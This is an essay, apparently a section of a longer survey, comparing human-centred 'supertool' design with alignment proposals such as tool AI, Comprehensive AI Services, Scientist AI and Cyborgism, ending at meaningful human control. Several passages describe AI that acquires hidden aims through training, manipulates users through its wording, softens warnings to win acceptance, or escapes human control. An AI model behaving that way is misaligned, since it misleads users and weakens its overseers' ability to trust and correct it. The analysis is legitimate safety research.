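Shneiderman writes in his 2020 paper that HCAI methods are "more likely to produce designs that are Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". This describes how designs tend to turn out, so it allows for badly built supertools, and nothing else in the paper commits him to calling the rebuilt adviser safe just because it is a supertool. His wording in 2022 is stronger in places. He tells engineers that letting people decide how much control to keep over specific tasks is "far safer" than aiming for full automation, and he promises on his project page that HCAI "will reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies". These stronger claims still only compare HCAI with other approaches.

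He also accepts automation without continuous human control once it has a good record. In the 2020 paper he says that "effective and proven designs" can run with less supervision, and he expects cars eventually to need less driver control as regional centres take over more of the supervision. In 2022 he adds that computers should take over tasks they can do reliably and safely, though he wants people to be able to override them. This standard is harder for a new AI model to meet than for a lift, because the model has no long record.

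Shneiderman supports his case mostly with examples of well-designed products. One good camera is enough to show that high automation and high human control can go together. To show that supertools are usually safer, he would need to compare them, including ones that failed, with autonomous systems that do the same work. He seems aware of this, since in the abstract of a 2020 commentary he expects others to challenge and refine his ideas, and quantitative and qualitative research to validate them.

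### When the user cannot judge the output

The camera, the lift and the thermostat make the case for supertools look easier than it is, because their users can tell whether they got what they wanted. The photographer sees the picture, the passenger sees the floor number and the homeowner feels the heat.

Someone who reads no Japanese can use AI to translate a letter into Japanese, choose a formal tone, compare three versions and undo every change. All these controls work, but she still doesn't know whether the translation matches what she meant. A better model that lets her send longer and more complicated letters increases automation but may reduce her control over their meaning.

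In his early case for direct manipulation, Shneiderman wrote that users can see immediately whether their actions serve their goals and change direction if not. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman quoted an earlier version of this claim in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* in the 1980s and asked, "Can this really be true?" It is true of dragging a file to the bin but often false of prescribing a drug, because the screen shows at once that the order went through, while the harm may appear days later.

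Suppose the prescribing software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A doctor who rejects one in twenty, but cannot tell good advice from bad, will on average stop one of the wrong recommendations and 49 of the right ones. If she can recognise half of the wrong ones, she will stop ten. She has the same screen and the same authority to reject recommendations in both cases, so the hospital cannot use them to judge how much control she has over what happens to patients.

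Shneiderman assigns complex, poorly understood tasks to the upper right quadrant of his framework, where he wants the most human control. This is awkward because those are often the tasks on which people find it hardest to judge an answer. He acknowledges related problems, such as skills that fade when automation does the work and the difficulty of staying alert when there is little to do. In the 1990s he also expected users to quickly distrust software that was occasionally wrong, but that safeguard depends on users noticing the mistakes.

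Shneiderman's pain pump example suggests that dividing control between people is better than giving one person more controls. The patient is the best judge of her own pain but a poor judge of a safe dose, so she triggers the doses while the pump's lockout and the clinicians guard against an overdose. The hospital could divide the work on its prescribing software similarly, with the doctor choosing the treatment and a specialist team comparing outcomes, though the team can still miss harm that is rare or looks like the ordinary decline of someone old and ill.

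## Thought experiments in which a tool does harm without acting

Alignment researchers also worry about users who cannot judge a tool's output, but they came to the problem through thought experiments about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. The debate began with a proposal to make such AI safe by building it as a tool.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky was trying to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought well of its work. The institute feared an AI that would pursue goals of its own. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to build one. If a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers could have it report the results and do nothing else. In the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over a short program that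 Karnofsky wrote to make the idea precise. It has four steps:

1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. Go through every possible action and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome against the request and keep the best.
4. Report the best action on a display like that of Google Maps, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

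Karnofsky thought that only the prediction in the second step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) made the idea public in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May, which criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. By his definition, a tool makes the same calculation as an agent but shows it to the user, including other actions that scored well, instead of acting on it. The quiz-playing program Watson could work as an agent by answering aloud on television, or as a tool by listing its best candidate answers with a score for each.

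This argument assumes that calculating can be cleanly separated from acting. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two in most or all modern software. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any of them out. Some critics had told him that a powerful AI would have to act just to gather data. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and could display a recommendation to collect more if needed.

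In 2011, Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, including superweapons. But he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one who let other people impose checks and balances.

Tallinn was more worried about the prediction step. He suggested that a program built to answer questions might have an implicit goal, such as making its answer as likely as possible to come true. He also pointed out that somebody could turn the tool into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best next step and carrying it out. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts the writer Gwern's later argument that tools would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents, which would give people a reason to turn tools into agents.

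### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky on LessWrong within three months. He accepted that a tool might be the best design. But he objected that "tool" described how the system looked from outside, and that the work of making it safe would have to be done in parts of the program that Karnofsky had named but not explained.

He began with how a program searches for a plan. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, but even Google Maps takes shortcuts instead of checking every possible route. The route it shows therefore depends on those shortcuts as well as on what counts as a good route. There are far more possible plans for curing a disease than routes across a city, so a program would have to propose one without checking most of the others. Its answer would reflect the kinds of plan that its search method generates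 most easily.

The report to the user is no simpler. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may not even be able to confirm that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. They would have to take the recommendation on faith, however well designed the display was.

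Suppose the designers therefore require the program to give reports that people understand. It must then choose its words partly by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky took an example from a forum user. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only displays a sentence, which says that he will soon die in terrible pain and that this prediction is 99.999 per cent reliable. In despair he kills himself. By the program's measure this was an excellent answer, because the prediction came true, the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

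Several readers objected that Yudkowsky was still describing an agent. One wrote that a tool is a decision-support system for a small world that its makers understand, such as planning where products go on a shop's shelves. A system with so limited a scope seemed unable to cause the disasters that worried the institute. This argument defends the tools people already had, but Karnofsky had told Tallinn that his imagined system was not necessarily narrow, and he claimed that artificial general intelligence could run as a tool.

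Another reader made the better objection that, in a proper tool, the part that finds the answer is separate from the part that words it, so nothing selects the wording for its effect on the patient. Somebody would have to program the deadly prophecy deliberately. One commenter suggested enforcing the separation by having the program plan for an imaginary user who always follows advice. Frightening or flattering the real user would then serve no purpose.

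The counter-argument was that a program might not need to be deliberately programmed to predict the effects of its own reports. Those reports are events in the world, and a general predictor with plenty of data about the world could learn what they lead to. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection asked whether the prediction step is supposed to predict what will happen if people carry out an action or what will happen if the program displays it. The deadly prophecy can arise only from a program that predicts the effects of displaying the action.

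The readers were right about the program that Karnofsky wrote, because its last step only describes an action already chosen. His argument is much weaker for a language model, because the same parameters produce the recommendation and the sentence that presents it, and training adjusts both together. No line of code marks where calculation ends and display begins. Karnofsky limited his claim to AI in which programmers can separate the two, so a chatbot may fall outside it even though it only displays text.

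Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers had repeatedly coped with the difficulties Yudkowsky described, but Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison with ordinary software. Karnofsky concluded that they had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and had thought the tool-agent distinction was probably one of them. He changed his view after getting to know the field better, though he may still have believed that a tool is safer than an agent.

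### The fusion generator

Yudkowsky's example involves a program that selects its words by their consequences. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* saw a risk even in programs that don't do this. The commenter wrote that a program that only gives driving directions is probably fine, but that people might follow a big, complicated plan without understanding why it worked, and that most of the benefit of advanced AI would come from such plans.

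In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed this point into a full scenario in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A user asks a tool called GPT-N, an imagined successor to the text-generating GPT models, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage to power his house. He builds the generator from GPT-N's design, finds that it works exactly as promised and puts the plans online. Soon the world has cheap, clean electricity.

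The user never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes if he had, but his request didn't call for that information. Once the plans are in wide use, other people eventually work it out, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

The tool answers truthfully and takes no action, and its user meets most or all of the condition that Karnofsky set in 2011. He is neither greedy nor malicious, and he shares the benefits with everybody. Nothing in the story suggests that he would have resisted checks and balances, but the people checking him would also have had to think of the question.

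Shneiderman's interface principles would not obviously have helped. A preview would have shown the user the generator, but not the harm it could lead to. He could undo any change to the design on his own screen, but he couldn't recall the plans from everyone who had downloaded them. Wentworth similarly objects to proposals to limit AI to reversible actions, because sharing information is irreversible and an AI that shares none would be of little use.

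Wentworth generalizes from this case. A table saw is safe if its operator uses it safely, and that is usually good enough because anyone can see how a saw might hurt them. Powerful AI is attractive mainly because it can reason about problems too complicated for people, but people are also least likely to know what could go wrong with those problems, or what to ask. He therefore argues that a system is not safe if its safety depends on the user asking the right questions, and he compares that user to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw.

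In the comments he says that either people use the AI only on problems they understand, and give up most of its value, or the system itself has to make sure its answers are safe.

### A fault in the interface

Wentworth allows that tools can be designed to be safe. Some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, because a designer anticipated that accident. He wants AI designers to show the same foresight, and describes the generator case as partly a failure of interface design. To explain this to a sceptical reader, he retells a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by mistake when coming in to land. Fixing a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem without requiring more careful pilots.

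Human-centred designers could accept all of this, since the same reasoning is behind one of Shneiderman's own examples, the jet engine that allows reverse thrust only when the plane is on the ground. They could apply it to GPT-N by including a list of dangerous uses with every engineering design, whether or not the user asked for one.

Wentworth prefers relying on designers to relying on users because a designer has to get a safety question right only once, while users have to get it right every time. In a hypothetical case where users forget a vital question once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that somebody has forgotten it is about 63 per cent after 1,000 uses and over 99 per cent after 5,000. If the designers have a one in ten chance of overlooking the question, the risk stays at 10 per cent however often people use the system. However, this comparison doesn't account for the fact that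 a designer's oversight is present in every copy, while a user's lapse affects only one design.

The aeroplane story also makes the designer's job look easier than it would be with AI. The designers knew which two levers pilots confused because pilots kept confusing them. When a commenter questioned the analogy, Wentworth offered one with so many levers, switches and dials that nobody can test every combination, and some settings matter only in combination with others. Somebody writes down a way to extend the flaps, and it works, except that it also retracts the landing gear if one other switch is in the wrong position between four and five o'clock on a Thursday.

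For this reason he goes further than most human-centred designers would. He thinks that as AI takes on more complex problems, it becomes more important for the AI to have its own model of what people want and to fit its solutions to that model. The reliability of a list of dangerous uses depends on how its entries are chosen.

### Whether ordinary precautions would be enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, at first could not see why the example was worth describing. He wrote in the comments that nothing is inherently safe, and that nobody would give a knife to a baby. He thought an argument about risk should show that the harm is both serious and reasonably likely. He also thought Wentworth had missed the usual argument for tool AI, that a tool would not work against people because it would not optimise for anything. Shah was unsure whether that argument succeeds, but the example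 of a well-meaning man with a generator does not test it.

After Wentworth explained the levers and the dilemma, Shah found the argument more reasonable but still too strong. He suspected that accident rates had fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. Programmers already use software tools to catch their own errors, and people in large companies delegate checks to one another. He accepted that AI would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but perhaps not until well after advanced AI arrived. Until then, he thought it was fine to rely on people for part of it.

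Shah used Wentworth's own picture, in which every use of an unsafe system is a roll of the dice. If the rate of rolling falls fast enough, the total number of rolls stays limited. For example, if people make one serious mistake in the first decade and the average number halves every decade after that, the expected total never exceeds two. This is reassuring about table saws and most software, but less so about warheads built in garages, because the rate falls only if people survive each mistake and learn from it, and they cannot withdraw the plans afterwards.

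Another reader asked whether the AI mattered to the story, since a human inventor could have spent years designing the same generator and overlooked the same danger. Society could reduce that risk through ordinary measures such as compulsory training for inventors, structured interviews and "red teams" that look for harmful uses. These measures would miss some dangers, as would any AI.

Wentworth basically agreed that the story did not need GPT-N, but he wanted the ability to notice subtle problems to grow in step with the ability to build things. This is a fair answer. An inventor who works on fusion for years learns a great deal of physics and has many chances to notice that the device could explode, while someone who receives a finished design in an afternoon learns almost nothing. The red team would face designs that none of its members could have produced, and possibly far more of them.

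One commenter proposed keeping such a powerful tool in the hands of its designers. Wentworth thought restricted access was necessary in this case but not sufficient, because a small group with good intentions could ask for a generator, fail to ask about bombs and release the plans. Another commenter saw the story as a problem of dangerous technology becoming widely available, and thought the remedies were to control who can obtain and modify the model. Both proposals would reduce the number of people who could make the mistake.

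The simplest suggestion was to ask the tool which questions to ask. The user could have typed, "Is it a good idea to share these plans?" Wentworth gave several reasons to expect this to fail. If the AI replies that the design is safe and gives its reasons, a user who cannot evaluate them is no better off. Developers who trained an AI to suggest good safety questions would be rewarding questions that seemed good to the people scoring them. Acting on malicious advice even once could do permanent damage.

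These are serious problems, but they do not arise in the generator story as Wentworth first told it. There, GPT-N would have given a true answer about the bomb. A user who asked for the three most dangerous things about the design would very probably have learned of it and could have kept the plans private. Wentworth's reply works only if the tool's answers may be false, or if the user cannot know that they are true.

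### Omission and a hidden aim

The argument thus conflates two ways a tool can do harm. The tool can be indifferent to a danger and fail to mention it because nobody asked. Or it can have a hidden aim, because training has made it favour outputs that serve something other than what its user wants.

The hospital's prescribing software could fail in either way. In a small-scale version of the fusion generator case, a doctor asks which painkiller acts fastest for a broken hip. The software correctly names one, but the drug is dangerous in combination with a blood thinner that the patient takes. The software would have reported the interaction if the doctor had asked, but she was in a hurry and didn't.

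Now suppose the developers trained the software by rewarding it whenever a doctor accepted its recommendation. Warnings make doctors hesitate, so training gradually favours answers with fewer and milder warnings. This time the doctor does ask about drug interactions, but she gets a reassuring reply because such replies led to acceptance during training.

Asking the right question exposes an omission, but a tool with a hidden aim may just give another misleading answer. A designer can prevent many omissions by having the software check for drug interactions every time and show the result. But software that has learned to win acceptance may describe those interactions in mild terms. The hospital would then need a separate source of information, such as a hand-written database of interactions, or evidence about what the model computes. Researchers have since trained models to hide an aim, so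 this failure is possible in practice.

One commenter on the fusion scenario imagined that 99 per cent of the people who invented such a reactor would see the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 per cent would publish. A model trained to continue human text would learn only from those who published. Asked for a reactor, it would write the article of an inventor who had not noticed the risk of a bomb. This case is hard to classify because the model has no aim that conflicts with its user's, but its failure to mention the bomb is not an accident either, since the training data excluded the inventors who saw the danger.

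Both failures count against the claim that a system is safe because of its form alone, since even an imaginary case can refute that claim if it is coherent. Omission does not refute the weaker view that a tool is safe under certain conditions. It adds the condition that someone, preferably the designer, must ensure that the dangerous facts reach the user.

A hidden aim is a harder problem for the view that tools are safe under certain conditions, because training has shaped the outputs that reviewers check. Those conditions would have to include some assurance about the tool's internals.

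Neither failure shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. An agent as indifferent as GPT-N could have built the generator and published the plans on its own, and software that had learned to avoid warnings would be more dangerous if it also ran the pump. The commenter who worried about people following complicated plans thought that an AI that could only give directions would need somewhat more intelligence to take over the world than one that could act. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side argued that failures of sufficiently advanced tools and agents would be mostly indistinguishable, but did not deny that the two might differ somewhat in safety.

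A reader of the fusion scenario pointed out that an agent able to infer its user's values might have realised that he would not want people to be able to generate fusion power in a garage if they could also build bombs there. Such an agent would be safer than GPT-N, which does not take the user's values into account. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of agency, because the agent also understands better what its user wants. The same reader feared that the agent might misjudge those values or manipulate the user, and preferred a system that helps only when it has good reason to think the user understands the consequences. A tool could do this by explaining the risks to the user before displaying the plans.

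### How likely such cases are

None of these stories includes an estimate of how often the harm would happen. For the fusion case to come true, a simple garage reactor must be possible, the design must convert easily into a bomb, the model must be able to work this out, and the plans must spread before the user or anyone he consults thinks to ask about it. Wentworth stipulates all of this, as a thought experiment allows, but he gives no probabilities from which to estimate the overall likelihood.

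Some readers disputed the details. One objected that someone building a nuclear weapon needs more than a design, because they must also obtain materials and hide the work. As evidence that plans alone are not enough, this reader mentioned a truck driver who had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Another replied that the copy had no uranium core and was therefore not a weapon. Wentworth's general argument would still hold with a different example, but the exchange is relevant to how much anyone should fear this particular disaster.

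The story's vividness can also mislead, because a warhead built in a garage is easier to remember than a slightly inefficient generator, though nothing in the argument makes the warhead more probable. One reader, who already believed that making AI safe is extremely hard, thanked Wentworth for such an evocative example and suspected that people in the field disagree partly because these scenarios feel more realistic to some of them than to others.

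The same caution applies to Karnofsky's reassuring example, Google Maps. It shows that a useful tool can exist without any drive to deceive its users, and the generator example shows that a truthful tool can lead to disaster. Neither example can be used to estimate how many of a hospital's prescriptions will go wrong next year because a doctor failed to ask about a blood thinner. *Tools versus agents* imagines someone asking a tool how to prevent human suffering. The tool lists two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. Anybody would reject the first plan. Researchers can use experiments to study how often people would notice a fatal step on page 40 of the second.

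## Tool proposals from alignment researchers and the conditions they attach

Like Karnofsky, other researchers worried about advanced AI have proposed building it as a tool, but they add conditions about the system itself. Eric Drexler wants AI services with limited tasks, Yoshua Bengio wants a predictor whose training gives it no goals, and Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who writes as janus want a person to do all the steering.

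### Drexler's bounded services

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) starts from how companies already produce AI, which is through research and development, a collection of tasks. AI can take over those tasks one after another, and this speeds up the development of further AI. Eventually a collection of AI services could handle almost any task, including building new services. The collection as a whole would then have general intelligence, and no single program would need it. Agents still have a place, but in a 2018 talk Drexler described them as products rather than the centre of the technology.

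Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, summarises its safety features in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and is "myopic", meaning it focuses on doing the current job well rather than maximising something over the whole future. Google Translate already works like this. Services can also compete with and criticise one another, so a group of them need not behave like one agent with one goal.

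A hospital that followed Drexler's proposal might replace its prescribing software with several services. One would read the patient's weight and kidney function from the record, another would propose a dose, and a third would check for drug interactions. Their training would not reward long-term planning. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the dosing service could still propose the wrong dose for frail patients if its training records left them out.

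Drexler's proposal relies mainly on limits on scope for safety. It does not require a user to direct each service, and some services may be agents. Shneiderman's definition of a supertool, by contrast, requires a user in charge but sets no limit on how much the tool can do.

Ngo's main objection is that developers will find it hard to make a very powerful service safe by itself, but will struggle to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Somebody would also have to build an "overseer" to combine services for new tasks, and it would need the broad knowledge and long-range planning that Drexler hoped to avoid.

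Ngo also expects commercial pressure to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. It may then combine the services into one system instructed to maximise shareholder value.

According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this last outcome would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. On the competition problem, Drexler argues that few customers will want a unified agent, because systems of services will do the same work as well or better. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete. Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services is much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he doubts whether the world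 will stop at services.

Language models have since given some support to both Drexler and Ngo. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, draft contracts and write code, much as Ngo expected when he argued that unifying services that need similar abilities would be efficient. A company can still give such a model one short job at a time and keep no memory between jobs. But these limits come from how the company uses the model, so the company can lift them without retraining it.

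### Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, tries to make AI safe through how developers train the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system poses a danger of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to reporting probabilities, and have no goals.

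They define goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has such a preference because it favours winning. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if its developers score it only on the accuracy of its probabilities, but it acquires one if the developers artificially give cats twice the weight of dogs.

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories about what causes what, and an "inference machine" takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It should not rely on a single theory. Ideally it would average over all of them:

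P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The weight of each theory, P(theory | data), depends on how well the theory accounts for the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight.

The frail patients show why averaging might help. The hospital's records contain no frail patients, so they fit equally well with the theory that the usual dose suits everybody and the theory that frail people need less. If the second theory takes one more bit to state, the first gets a weight of two-thirds and the second one-third. If the first theory puts a frail patient's chance of serious harm at 1 per cent and the second at 40 per cent, the weighted average is 14 per cent, which would alarm most doctors. A model that had settled on the simpler theory would report 1 per cent, and Bengio and colleagues say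 that ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence.

The method fails if the world model never generates the theory about frailty. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for good theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. They propose including every existing human theory among the candidates. This would probably protect the frail patients, since doctors already know about frailty, but it would not help with a danger that nobody has discovered.

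### Training a predictor without goals

A system that only reports probabilities could still have a hidden aim if training left it free to choose among answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective with a single best solution, so that each question has one correct probability given the theories and the data. Changing an answer to influence the reader would make it less accurate and lower its score. Real training only approximates the best solution, so they would estimate the error and reject actions more readily when it is large.

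They would also train Scientist AI to distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true". A language model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate people who lie or protect themselves. Scientist AI is meant to explain why a person made a claim without adopting the claim or the person's motives.

Another safeguard is to ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. This would block the deadly self-fulfilling prophecy in Yudkowsky's example, because the patient in that world would never read the AI's message.

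*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal version of the central idea, "consequence invariance". It defines a set of transformations that shuffle consequences, and requires the training objective J to give a predictor Q the same score after any such shuffle σ:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

In practice, training must not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out the prescribing software whose developers rewarded it each time a doctor accepted its advice, because acceptance is an effect of the answer. Shneiderman's principles contain no such rule, so a designer could apply them by adding sliders, previews and an undo button to that software without changing the reward.

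The paper then proves an upper bound on the probability of harm from a predictor with a guardrail. The proof assumes that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were at the start. Consequence invariance gives a reason to believe this, because the effects of deployment provide no direct signal that would select for dangerous predictors. Something else in training might still favour them indirectly, such as a shortcut that improves accuracy and happens to come with a bad disposition. The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the assumption holds, which someone would have to check for each real training run.

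### What exists so far and who could misuse it

Bengio and colleagues planned to start by fine-tuning an existing model to generate hypotheses about what might go wrong, and to use it as a guardrail. They left the more ambitious step, training a full Scientist AI from scratch, for later. They acknowledged that researchers had tried the necessary inference methods only on domain-specific theories that were short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

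The experiments since then have not tested the full design. LawZero's *Research*, a page from the developer of Scientist AI, describes tests on Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers either switched off some of a model's internal activations or added random noise to them while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training and add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell the two situations apart, which matters for safety. But these were ordinary language models, and the results are not evidence that a Scientist AI would work. LawZero still describes guardrails for agents and contributions to scientific breakthroughs as things it expects in the future.

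Even a perfect Scientist AI would be open to Tallinn's old objection that a simple program could turn a tool into an agent by carrying out its answers. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. They require this guard to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and they add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

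This guardrail would help against omissions like the one in the fusion generator story, because it could check every design for dangerous uses before anyone saw it. It would be much weaker against someone who obtains a copy of the system and runs it without the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls. This is close to Shneiderman's view that safety depends on organisations, but it also requires a more trustworthy model.

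### Keeping a person at the wheel

In 2023 Dupuis and janus proposed using language models for alignment research without building agents. *Cyborgism* recommends "base models", which have learned only to predict the next piece of text. The post calls them simulators because they can continue a physics lecture, a quarrel or a fairy tale equally well, with no lasting preference about where the text should go. The person supplies the purpose and is in control of the resulting "cyborg" because "the human is the only one steering".

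Their main example is Loom, a program that displays a model's possible continuations as a branching tree. The user generates several versions of the next passage, then continues from one or returns to an earlier branch. janus usually chose a new branch within a paragraph, picking from as few as a handful of versions to more than 100. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

Shneiderman would recognise much of this, since Loom makes alternatives visible and lets the user go back. But *Cyborgism* makes safety depend on the model's training as well as the interface. It says that fine-tuning a model on human feedback, as OpenAI did to make ChatGPT, gradually makes it more goal-directed, so the model's own preferences shape everything the user receives. Shneiderman counts ChatGPT as a supertool, but for Dupuis and janus, putting a ChatGPT-style model behind Loom would let the model steer as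 well as the user, even though the interface stayed the same.

Dupuis and janus are also wary of AI that answers questions, unlike Karnofsky and, to some extent, Bengio. A good question-answerer has to stay on topic, remember a long argument and keep to the facts. Agents need the same abilities, so Dupuis and janus think research on powerful question-answerers is similarly risky, even if the finished product is safe.

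A commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of, which seems the most serious objection to cyborgism. Dupuis agreed that this was important and replied that the whole point was to work out how to build systems in which the human stays fully in control. This is a reasonable research aim, but it implies that the proposal had no test for its own central condition. The post also lists a formal account of agency among the things still to do.

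Loom shows why such a test is difficult. Choosing one of 16 continuations amounts to four yes-or-no decisions, while a paragraph of 100 words may contain dozens of choices that the user did not make. Many of these are trivial, but others may introduce an idea that shapes the next ten pages. janus reported being able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but also found that much more seemed to come out than went in. Another reader concluded that "the human is doing the steering" is not true without qualification, because some steering also happens within the model's passages.

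A user's sense of control may not be enough to show that the user is in control. One commenter described losing any barrier between his thoughts and the generated text, as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be invisible. Seeing several continuations at once, however, made any single one less absorbing. Someone who no longer notices the interface is badly placed to judge which ideas came from the model.

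Even if the person remains in control, the arrangement may be too slow to last. Several readers cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the maximum speedup when only part of a job can go faster. If a model instantly does a share p of the work, the whole job speeds up by at most 1/(1 − p), which is a factor of two when the model does half the work and ten when it does 90 per cent. A competitor who removes the person avoids this limit. One reply in the discussion accepted that AI acting alone would eventually outcompete people working with AI, but argued for keeping people involved as far as possible, since nobody yet knew how far that was. The evidence that cyborgism helps at all was mostly anecdotal, and janus wrote that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research.

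### Conditions that a user cannot see

A hospital can find out whether its prescribing software is a supertool by observing whether doctors understand the display, change the inputs and reject bad suggestions. To find out whether the developers rewarded the model for winning doctors' acceptance, the hospital would need training records, which a supplier might be unwilling to provide.

The user's control and the model's trustworthiness can also conflict. A guardrail built on Scientist AI might block a doctor's order because it estimated a 14 per cent chance of serious harm. The doctor would have less control than she has with the sliders, but her patient might be safer. Shneiderman already accepts this kind of restriction when a jet engine's controls block reverse thrust in the air, but there an engineer can inspect the gauge in the landing gear. The hospital would be relying on a probability,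 and would want to know how accurate such estimates had been for similar patients.

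## Meaningful human control and the tracking condition

A guardrail that blocks a doctor's order takes a decision away from her, but she might accept the reason for the block. Whether she is in control therefore depends on more than who makes the final decision. Philosophers of technology have tried to describe this wider kind of control, which they call meaningful human control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of decisions to kill, and many realised that having a soldier present would not be enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on decides nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what makes control meaningful, and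 set out to supply one. They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars but thought their ideas applied equally to automated decisions based on machine learning.

### From moral responsibility to machines

They start from a theory of moral responsibility that John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, and guidance control has two parts.

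The process by which she decides must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who knows he should go outside to help someone, but cannot make himself do it, lacks this kind of control. The process must also be her own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin does own the process, because she knows the method is random and so can't shift responsibility to the coin.

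Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide. Fischer and Ravizza's first requirement then becomes the tracking condition, and their second the tracing condition. Both are necessary for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since a commander who wants to spare children needs to know whether any are present.

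Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means to respond. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal at Wimbledon, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television, believing that Federer has won. Rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, though Federer did go on to win. The fan's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, knowledge requires a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different.

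Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that failed in the same way. It learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without error, but it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the animals even while its answers were correct. Tracking therefore concerns what a system would do across many possible situations, including untested ones. It does not require perfection, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

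The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The condition is not met if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to a commander who accepts it but overestimates the weapon. Users ought to check whether a system lets them do what they should, and designers ought not to make that check unduly difficult.

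### Whose reasons the system tracks

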